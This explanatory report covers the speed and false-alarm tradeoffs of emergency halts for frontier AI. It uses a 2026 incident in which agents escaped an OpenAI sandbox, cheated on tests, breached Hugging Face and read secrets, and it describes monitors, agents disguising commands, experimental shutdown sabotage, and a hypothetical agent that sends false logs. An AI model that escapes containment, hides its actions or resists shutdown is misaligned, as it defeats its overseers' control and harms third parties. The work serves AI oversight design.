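# Speed and false alarms in emergency halts on frontier AI

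## What an emergency halt is and the two ways it can fail

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and sell. An emergency halt is an enforced stop to some or all of the training, internal use or public use of such a model. Politicians and journalists usually call the mechanism for this a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, defines a kill switch as something that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Because people order an emergency halt based on what they believe, before they have all the facts, a halt quick enough to help against a fast danger will sometimes be triggered when there is no danger.

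In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke out of an OpenAI test environment, and OpenAI responded by limiting how long staff may spend checking an alert before they pause the work. A US government order led Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Members of Congress have proposed new shutdown powers, and *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) cites the summer's incidents as a reason for them.

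### What there is to stop

A training run, a long computation on thousands of chips, produces a model. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, restricting inference and restricting post-training (the later rounds that refine a model's behaviour) as separate capacities, because stopping the next training run does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. Developers make a similar distinction in their safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the conditions for halting deployment separately from those for halting development.

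The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes how OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold after that.

A company can also stop its own staff from using a model it has not yet released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such halt. OpenAI paused access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures during limited internal use that the company's earlier tests had not captured. Previous models had stopped at the limits of their environment, but this one often kept trying, and OpenAI found it looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the sealed-off computing space meant to contain it.

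Public access is a third target, and the hardware is a fourth. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and that disconnecting a data centre may also disrupt much that the halt was not meant to stop.

Agents complicate emergency halts because a model only produces output, and other software acts on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, uses the example of an email. The model outputs a request to send one, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends it. An operator can therefore halt the agent by revoking the program's passwords or cutting its connection, even if the model keeps producing output. But an agent may work through several services controlled by different firms, and stopping it at one can leave it running at another.

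The difficulty of a halt therefore depends heavily on where the model is running. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, who says a local cutoff is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one is almost impossible. Barnett and colleagues likewise think a model confined to data centres would be fairly easy to shut down, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. An emergency halt is mostly useful while somebody still knows where the model is running, which is one reason to want it to be fast.

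### Who can order it

The developer is the obvious candidate to order a halt, though "the developer" may mean the chief executive or an engineer on the night shift. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a US government project to build AI that matches people in every area. She would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, and the President could also order a halt.

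A government can also order a private company to stop. Perez finds no American law written for AI that grants the power to halt a system in operation, so the US government has had to rely on other laws. Its June 2026 order was an export-control measure.

There are also automatic monitors, which are programs, often AI models themselves, that watch what an agent does and read the reasoning it writes out. At present they mostly alert people. OpenAI wants to move towards what Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes as fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Hall reports a more drastic idea from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, under which every data-centre chip would need a fresh message from the authorities each minute and would stop working without one. The chips would then halt without anyone ordering it, and a broken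 link would stop them even if there were no danger.

The person who orders a halt often cannot carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a given switch, which may not be the company that built the model. Perez describes a worse case, in which the people best placed to notice the danger have neither the authority nor the means to stop the system.

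### Where the time goes

Activation time runs from the first sign of danger to the moment the activity has stopped. It is a sum:

activation time = detection + checking + decision + execution

Detection lasts until a person or a monitor picks up the sign. This can take a while even with good instruments, because an agent may drift across a line through a series of small steps, each sensible on its own. But Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened.

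Checking means finding out whether the sign means what it seems to. Responders read logs, ask whose agent it is, and look for an innocent explanation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* limits this step to 30 minutes, the time staff have to establish that a serious alert is false.

Decision is the time it takes for a warning to reach someone with authority and for that person to say stop or carry on. Reaching the person can take longer than the choice itself. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a US system for urgent intelligence messages, set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

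Execution is the stop itself. Stopping a single training run is technically simple, but in Hastings-Woodhouse's account, getting the permissions would slow it down. Stopping an agent takes more work, because someone also has to find and cancel the tasks it has scheduled and the instructions it has already sent.

Splitting the time up like this helps show where a halt went wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June 2026. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Detection had worked, and checking had worked up to a point. The on-call staff then decided that the evaluation could go on, a decision that a faster off-switch would not have changed. Weeks later, agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

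A hair-trigger design halts on little evidence or with little time for checking. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal comes close to one. A worried engineer would go to a single point of contact, who would stop the run. The checking would come after the stop. The engineer might owe a written justification within the hour, and if the threat seemed credible, the case would go to the board within several more hours. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker who suspects a fault can pull a cable to stop the line.

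She also acknowledges that a saboteur could use the same power under cover of a safety concern. Staff could instead request a pause, which others would quickly review. Whether the review would be quick enough depends on how fast a model could get out of control, and experts disagree about that. She would keep the power to halt immediately but require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour, so that a bad halt does little harm. That seems sensible for a training run, which can wait an hour, but less obviously so for a public service that other people's work depends on.

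### Four outcomes

Perez begins with about the simplest emergency stop, the red button beside an escalator. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The opposite failure is pressing the button for no reason, which can also hurt people because an abrupt stop may throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Boston's authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped someone else in July, the stop came within about two minutes because less time went to noticing the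 problem and deciding to act.

An AI halt can fail in the same two ways. It can also succeed in two ways, because leaving harmless work alone counts as a success even though nobody notices it. All the examples in the table are real except the last, which is invented.

| Outcome | Real danger? | Halt in time? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | OpenAI paused internal access to a model that had begun to misbehave in ways its tests had not captured |
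| Missed danger | Yes | No, or too late | Axios reported that OpenAI staff reviewed an alert and let the evaluation run, weeks before the breach |
| False halt | No | A halt came anyway | Perez cites an agent that shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name |
| Correct inaction | No | No halt | A monitor flags an odd command, an engineer sees that it is routine maintenance, and the agent carries on |

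The hit was fairly easy because staff had already watched the model misbehave. The false halt was small, with one agent obeying a forged order, but it did some damage because the agent also deleted its files. Real cases of failing to halt are also easier to find than real cases of needless halts. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that he kept, nothing stopped the system. A database of harms will contain very few needless halts, because a needless halt usually leaves no AI harm to report, so the figure can't show how common they are or whether halting too little is the main problem.

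Two rates describe how well a halt performs. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that trigger it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe periods in which it goes off. To judge how far to trust a given alarm, you also need the base rate, which is how often danger occurs in the periods being watched.

When a danger is rare, even a working monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones, because there are so many safe days on which it can make a mistake. Suppose a monitor watches a system for 1,000 days, and there is a real danger on two of them. It catches both, but it also raises a false alarm on one in a hundred of the 998 safe days, which is about ten. The staff get about twelve alarms, of which about ten are false.

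Nobody knows the base rate for frontier AI. Perez reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs, but researchers had designed those scenarios to provoke sabotage. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16 per cent. Perez notes that no real-world rates exist. A long period without detected incidents would not establish one either, since a more capable system might avoid exactly the attempts that people would detect.

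### Less time to check

Checking an alert improves the evidence about it, so a designer who shortens the check has to decide how to handle alerts that are still unclear when time runs out. Suppose ten alerts come in and responders can settle six within ten minutes. Of the other four, three are harmless and one is real, but responders can't yet tell which. A rule to halt when in doubt would cause three false halts, while a rule to carry on would miss one real danger. With the same evidence and time, a designer can trade one kind of error for the other but can't eliminate both.

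More time would make it possible to tell the four apart, but the danger may come first. The extra checking then causes a missed danger, because the correct order comes too late. Better evidence, or a faster way to get it, would help with this problem, and there is plenty of room for improvement. Axios reports that in tests of the monitoring for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight set off the monitor every time.

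### Warnings that stay in dispute

The table applies only if someone eventually finds out whether the danger was real. When a warning is ambiguous, informed people may disagree about it even after the event. The June 2026 order is an example, since Anthropic and the government disagreed about what the evidence showed. OpenAI's slowdown that summer is also hard to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that an upcoming model "may meet" the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. If the model had fallen just short, some people would have called the pause a false halt and others ordinary prudence.

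Part of the difficulty is that stopping a dangerous system also prevents the damage that would have shown the halt was justified. When staff let such a system run, the damage will often show that they were wrong, as it did after 27 June. With AI, the record may also be unreliable, because models in experiments have hidden what they could do and denied what they had done.

Any count of false halts depends on who is counting. Even when both are honest, a company that has lost a week's revenue will tend to classify doubtful cases as false alarms, while the official who ordered the halt will tend to classify them as justified. A designer can reduce these disputes by specifying beforehand what evidence would count as a danger, but some will never be resolved, so the halt system has to keep working even when people disagree about whether the last halt was right.

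## Working out how fast the halt must act

An emergency halt is fast enough if it finishes before the danger causes something that stopping can't undo. Some dangers may take weeks to reach that point and others minutes, so no single speed suits every halt. A designer has to estimate how long a particular danger takes and make sure the halt finishes within that time.

### Drawing up a time budget

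Call the time from the first sign of danger to the point of no return the window. Detection, checking, decision and execution all have to fit inside it, with some margin in case the estimate is wrong. Checking gets whatever time the rest leaves over:

time for checking = window − detection − decision − execution − margin

In an invented case, the window is four hours and the margin is half an hour. Detection takes an hour, reaching someone with the authority to order a halt takes 90 minutes, and carrying out the halt takes another hour. That leaves no time for checking, so the staff would have to halt on an unchecked alarm or risk being late. Now suppose the engineer on call already has the authority and a tested tool carries out the order, so that ordering the halt and carrying it out take ten minutes each. The window is still four hours, but the staff have 130 minutes to check whether the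 danger is real.

The window is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it depends on which harm the halt is meant to prevent. If the harm is the theft of a private file, the window closes once someone has copied it, because nobody can recall the copy. A stolen password leaves more time, since an operator can still cancel it. The window may also close before any damage is visible. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that containment may not work if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. In that case the window closes when the system gets hold of the extra computers or accounts.

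Estimates of how quickly people could lose control of an AI system vary widely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats a gradual loss as more likely than an instant one. Its five warning levels end at the point where corrective measures no longer work and few ways to contain the system remain. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, thinks some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For example, a group of AI systems competing for resources could use up an energy supply or a financial market's liquidity before anyone can step in.

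Both could be right, since a pattern may build up over months while each incident in it plays out in hours. A designer still has to plan for the fast end of the plausible range, because a halt built for dangers of typical speed will come too late for faster ones.

### The July 2026 incident, hour by hour

The breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case to practise on. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents could still reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They found flaws in that service and used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where they looked for ways to cheat on the test.

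The times below come from OpenAI's technical report. The last column counts from the moment the agents reached the internet in July.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Hours elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | 0 |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company | 32 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives up confidential data | 77 |
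| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | 88 |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face's private source code | 121 |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity | 276 |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as access keys | 279 |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test runs | 282 |

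If the harm to prevent was the loss of Hugging Face's confidential data, the window for halting was about 77 hours. OpenAI missed even this fairly long window because detection alone took 276 hours, so an instant halt after the alert would still have been eight days late. If the harm was any intrusion into an outsider's system, the window was only 32 hours, less than half as long.

The attack on Hugging Face ended without an order from OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to stop. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data, and it connected its agents with the breach on 20 July.

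METR's account also shows why late detection makes the later steps harder. More than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Someone who noticed on the first evening would have had to deal with only a few dozen agents, most of them still asking each other for help.

The five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops mattered too, though by then the victim was OpenAI itself. Agents read the stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Just over an hour later they had full control of one of the underlying machines, and by 16:48 they had created an administrator account. OpenAI's timeline doesn't show how much of this period went to checking, deciding and stopping, but a response completed within two and a half hours would have stopped the agents before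 they did any of these things.

It is also hard to say when the halt was complete. OpenAI had fully blocked new launches of the test by 20 July and shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the model mainly responsible. It then found another version of the model still in use and shut that down on 29 July. Execution therefore took hours if the aim was to stop the test, and ten days if it was to stop the model. Anyone setting a time budget has to specify which aim it covers.

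### When OpenAI could have noticed

Timing the response from July starts too late, because there had been signs for weeks. In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the on-call staff let the test continue after it.

On 5 July, OpenAI nearly stopped the agents by accident. The agents had used the package service so heavily that it broke down, and responders found that someone had taken it over. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

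According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. People elsewhere in the company had seen it in May, and responders had come across it again in June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. In terms of the time budget, part of the company had already detected the problem, but that information did not reach the leaders handling the outage. Passing the May observation to the people on duty in July would have saved time and given them better evidence.

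### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced a new monitoring system on 18 August that works in stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which become more sophisticated and use more computing power at each stage. The investigators check the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

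OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system finds that an agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour. If those teams can't conclusively establish within a further 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model can use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. For Astra, the more capable model that OpenAI was then preparing, monitoring covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports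 that the company's earlier monitoring covered only the work it considered highest-risk, which did not include the tests that led to the breach.

Activation takes longer than the two half-hours combined. The first half-hour begins when the monitoring system flags a concern, which may be long after the activity started, and somebody still has to carry out the pause after the second ends. For that last step, OpenAI is working on a tool that would let responders stop tests across the whole company by type of workload, agent or task. It is also building a system that ends a test if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. OpenAI says its end goal is a set of tiered responses, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

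OpenAI says that its newer monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is believable, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was using a leaked token to attack an outside company.

Three things weaken the claim a little. During the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so the incident is an easy test for it. "More than a day" is also vague, and a page 25 hours before the breach would have come after the agents had run code in the Modal customer's application. Finally, a page only helps if the people who receive it act, and on 27 June the on-call staff did not. The new rule deals with this problem by making a pause the default.

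The next set of agents may also be less open. Forlini notes that, according to research by Anthropic and others, a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its aims. In July, METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. If agents did alter those logs, reading them for half an hour would be much less useful.

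Even if OpenAI's claim is true, it doesn't show that checking has to be short. With a day's notice, responders could have spent 12 hours checking the alert and another six deciding what to do and stopping the runs, and still protected Hugging Face. They lacked monitoring on the right tests. The case for a 30-minute limit comes from 19 July, when the agents got from the alert to the stored secrets in under three hours. A half-hour check would have left about two hours to decide and to stop the runs. A 30-minute limit therefore looks stricter than the first breach required but reasonable for the second. A company that doesn't know which kind it will face next has some reason to plan for the faster one.

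### When the developer can't stop the model

OpenAI was trying to stop its own models on systems that it ran or rented. A halt takes much longer if the model is running somewhere else and the people in charge can't or won't stop it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut off the electricity quickly.

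They list six possible responses in order of escalation. The developer, or the firm using the model, may notice the problem, cut off the agent's network access and revoke its passwords. The developer may shut down the model, or the data centre's operator may shut down the building. If those responses fail, the authorities can try to force network companies to disconnect the site. The last resort is to cut the site's power.

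The main example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending the firm false logs. Because of these logs, detection uses up weeks of the time budget. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on, so its own off switch is useless.

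Anyone who wants to cut the power must first find the machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites where an agent might be running are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites where it was trained. Disconnecting the right building from the grid may still not stop the agent, because data centres have backup power. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

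The legal position is the other source of delay. If the firms involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court, which takes time. They also point out that people may take too long to agree that control has been lost. A capable AI system could deliberately prolong that disagreement by deceiving the people who would have to order the shutdown.

The white paper considers a moderate danger on identifiable hardware, and its conclusion should not be extended to other cases. In a national catastrophe, officials might well ignore the legal obstacles. Cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to new machines faster than anyone can issue an order. A company needs nobody's permission to halt a test in its own cluster. Still, a designer should not budget only minutes for cutting the power.

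An effective halt looks harder once an agent has spread across many countries. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants thought an effective response was nearly impossible once the agents had spread, and they wanted a detailed plan in place before any such crisis. According to RAND's full report, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack only about a week after it happened. The exercise's designers assumed that delay, but it is plausible, since OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the Hugging Face breach even though it had the logs.

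A 2025 RAND paper by Vermeer examines three things governments could still try against a globally distributed rogue AI: shutting down the internet worldwide, disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, or using specialised AI tools against it. Vermeer finds none of them reliable, and thinks that using them at short notice would be risky and probably not enough.

### Which time to save first

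When the time budget exceeds the window, the designer has to save time somewhere. Using a tool to stop a test in two minutes instead of an hour takes no evidence away from the responders, but ending their check after 30 minutes instead of 90 loses whatever they would have learned in the other hour. A designer should therefore make every saving that loses no evidence before shortening the check.

Execution is a good place to start, because engineers can work on it in advance. Besides OpenAI's planned tool, Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft called Agent Kill Switch. It lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. Such a tool helps only if it covers everything the agent can use. OpenAI took ten days to find every version of its model, so an up-to-date list of what is running where may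 save more time than a faster switch.

Rehearsal also saves time, since people who have practised a halt don't have to work out the procedure during an emergency. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation protocols and test them in regular exercises. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, responders have to argue not only about what has happened but also about what would justify a halt, which they could have settled months earlier.

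The decision to halt can be quick if the authority to make it already exists. OpenAI plans to spell out who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. The bill described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability, after consulting the commerce secretary and the country's intelligence chief.

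That would remove some of the legal delay that worries Colgan and colleagues, though the consultation would itself take some time. They also complain more broadly that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the order. The bill addresses this when the developer still controls the model, but it is less clear how it would help with a licensed and altered copy in somebody else's data centre.

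Monitoring uses computing power, exercises take up staff time, and giving more people the authority to halt means that more people can use it badly. These drawbacks are fairly predictable, and the company can deal with them before an emergency, whereas a shorter check leads to more false halts later.

Checking can also become faster without becoming worse. If the automated investigators have already compiled a record of what the agent did, a responder may learn as much in 20 minutes as someone starting from raw logs would in two hours. It also helps to have a person on duty who knows the test and can say whether the agent's behaviour is normal. But a deadline that arrives before the useful answers do discards evidence. So a designer should measure how long responders take to settle real alerts before setting a limit, and should shorten the check only if the steps together still take too long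 after the others are about as quick as they can be.

Some dangers develop too quickly for human review. If the window is five minutes, no person will read the logs in time, so the halt must be automatic or it will come too late. Gruetzemacher would use automatic circuit-breakers, like those that suspend trading on a stock exchange, for accidental losses of control such as runaway interactions between AI systems. For an AI system that is deliberately resisting its operators, Gruetzemacher prefers a planned series of escalating measures that people authorise. A drawback is that a resisting system can use whatever time the authorisation takes.

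OpenAI's planned autonomous shutdown would save only execution time if the software waits for a person to confirm the alert before stopping the agents. If the software acts on the monitor's alert alone, it also saves the time spent on the human check, but the monitor then has to be accurate enough to work without that check. Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers are meant to be quick to reset, which would at least make a mistaken stop less disruptive.

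## Setting the level of evidence that triggers a halt

However fast a halt is, somebody has to decide how much evidence should trigger it. A company can build that decision into software or leave it to an engineer at the end of a 30-minute check. Either way, work stops once the evidence passes a certain level. Signal detection theory is one way to work out what that level should be. It grew out of efforts to distinguish real signals from electronic noise, as on a radar screen, and a 1966 textbook by David Green and John Swets, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, established it in psychology. Doctors and weather forecasters have also used it.

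### Two overlapping curves

A monitor might give each week of an AI system's activity a suspicion score. Dangerous weeks tend to score higher than safe ones, but an engineer running an unusual maintenance job can raise the score of a safe week, and an agent that hides its actions can lower the score of a dangerous one. If you plot how often each score occurs, you get two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for dangerous weeks further to the right.

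In a simplified example from Swets, Dawes and Monahan's *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), healthy eyes have internal pressures between 0 and 40 and eyes with glaucoma have pressures between 10 and 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. Better evidence shrinks the overlap, but Scurich (2022), in a study of algorithms that pick out airline passengers for extra screening, points out that some overlap remains however accurate the algorithm is.

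The separation, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the score is useless. At d′ = 3, only about 7 per cent of each curve lies on the wrong side of the halfway point. The threshold is the lowest score that triggers a halt. The hit rate is the share of the dangerous curve to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the safe curve to the right of it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

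People easily mistake a change in the threshold for a change in the separation. *Theory of Signal Detection*, from an introductory psychology text, gives the example of memory under hypnosis. Hypnotised people report more true memories but also more false ones. Their d′ is unchanged, and they are only readier to say yes. Likewise, a company whose staff become quicker to raise the alarm after an incident may catch more dangers without being any better at telling them from false alarms.

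The calculations below assume two bell curves of equal width. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, found that bell curves fit data from psychology experiments and several practical fields well, though often with unequal widths. There are too few real AI dangers to tell whether the same is true of them.

### The hit-rate curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The curve rises steeply at first, because relaxing a strict threshold slightly catches many more dangers and adds few false alarms. It then flattens, because few dangers remain uncaught and catching each one adds many false alarms. Changing the threshold only moves you along this curve, so catching more dangers at the same false-alarm rate requires a better monitor.

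Swets and colleagues give an example from breast screening. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer is at least 5 per cent might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. If the same radiologist acted at 2 per cent, they would find 95 of the cancers and wrongly flag 50 of the healthy women. Both results fit a d′ of about 1.7, so the radiologist is no more skilled in the second case.

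Leaving the threshold to individuals can lead to very inconsistent decisions. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks. Among the 121 technicians who used ultrasound, false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100 per cent. An AI company that tells its on-call engineers to use their judgement should expect some of the same variation in when they call a halt.

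### Deriving the best threshold

Let p be the base rate, the probability that any given week is dangerous before anyone looks at the evidence. The monitor then produces a score. The likelihood ratio of that score is how many times more often it occurs in dangerous weeks than in safe ones, which is the height of the dangerous curve at that point divided by the height of the safe curve. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this week is dangerous are

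odds of danger = (p / (1 − p)) × likelihood ratio

Halting in a safe week incurs the cost of a false halt, and carrying on in a dangerous week incurs the cost of a missed danger. Suppose that the two correct outcomes cost nothing. On average, halting is then the cheaper choice when

probability of danger × cost of a missed danger > probability of safety × cost of a false halt

Dividing both sides by the probability of safety and by the cost of a missed danger leaves the odds of danger on the left and the ratio of the two costs on the right. Putting in the expression for the odds gives the rule. Halt when

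likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false halt / cost of a missed danger)

Swets and colleagues give a fuller version, derived by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954, which also includes the benefits of correct decisions. Omitting these benefits is a simplification, since a justified halt also interrupts work, but it makes almost no difference if a missed danger is hundreds of times worse than an interruption. It matters more to count only the harm that the halt would have prevented when estimating how bad a missed danger is.

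The threshold therefore depends on where the monitor is used as well as on how good it is. Manufacturers set the thresholds of early HIV tests for screening donated blood, where a false positive wasted a pint of blood. Clinics then used the same thresholds to diagnose people. The same thresholds also applied to groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. Swets and colleagues calculate that, if the consequences of each outcome are held constant, the best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, would range from about 3,000 for the group with the lowest rate to about 1 for the group with the highest. A company that moves a monitor from a sealed test environment to a public service is making a similar change and should recalculate the threshold.

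### A weekly check, worked through

Suppose a company checks a system once a week, one week in 1,000 is dangerous (about one every 19 years), and the monitor has a d′ of 3. If a missed danger does 1,000 times as much harm as a false halt, the right-hand side of the rule is 999 × 1/1,000, or about 1. The company should halt whenever the score is even slightly more typical of a dangerous week than of a safe one. With equal bell curves, that puts the threshold halfway between the peaks. The table shows the results for this and other ratios of harm.

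| Cost of a missed danger ÷ cost of a false halt | Hit rate | False halts a year | Share of halts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 0.6 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 3.5 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 12 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 27 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 41 | 0.1% |

Raising the ratio from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the hit rate by five to six percentage points and adds eight to nine false halts a year. Because dangerous weeks are rare, this means about 3,000 extra false halts for each extra danger caught. That is worthwhile if a missed danger is 10,000 times as bad as a false halt, but not if it is only 1,000 times as bad.

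A d′ of 3 is an optimistic assumption. Swets and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the hit-rate curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. A d′ of 3 corresponds to an area of about 0.98. The best of the early HIV tests they discuss scored 0.97, and general radiologists reading mammograms scored 0.81. If the company's monitor had a d′ of only 2, then at a cost ratio of 1,000 it would catch 84 per cent of dangers and cause about eight false halts a year. A lower d′ makes both missed dangers and false halts more common, and shortening the observation time tends to reduce d′.

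### Why most halts are false even with a good monitor

The last column of the table gives the predictive value of a warning, which is the probability that the danger is real when the alarm goes off. It can be much lower than the hit rate, and the two are easy to confuse. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the hit rate is 93 per cent and the predictive value is 1.4 per cent.

The gap comes from the base rate, as it did for the monitor that watched a system for 1,000 days. Over 1,000 weeks, this monitor would cause about 67 false halts and roughly one needed halt. It would need a d′ of about 4.6 for half of its halts to be justified while still catching 93 per cent of dangers.

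HIV screening had the same problem in the early 1990s. *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), by Swets and colleagues, describes the screening of a company's employees, about 0.3 per cent of whom were infected. An employee who tested positive on both the screening test and the confirmatory test had only a 13 per cent chance of being infected. The paper reports that by the end of the decade, more accurate confirmatory tests had made false positives rare. This did not require accepting more missed infections, because the evidence had improved.

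A run of false halts is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is wrong. In the example, a company that follows the best policy will usually go years without a justified halt. The policy will be hard to defend to the people whose work it keeps stopping, but a designer can tell them in advance how many false halts to expect.

### The argument from catastrophic stakes

Some people will conclude from the table that the threshold should be very low. The worst outcomes people fear from frontier AI, such as a permanent loss of human control or a pandemic started with a model's help, could kill millions of people and would be irreversible. A false halt wastes money and time, but the company can restart the work afterwards. If a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as a false halt, halting is worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe is above about 1 in 10,000, even if more than 99 per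 cent of alarms are false.

The arithmetic is correct, and people already reason this way about smaller stakes. Missing a crack in an aircraft wing may kill everyone on board, whereas a false alarm takes a plane out of service for a while. Swets and colleagues point out that a lenient threshold, which seems to put lives over dollars, produces an unworkable number of false positives because cracks are rare. They want inspectors to put both the probabilities and the consequences into the formula, rather than set the threshold by the stakes alone.

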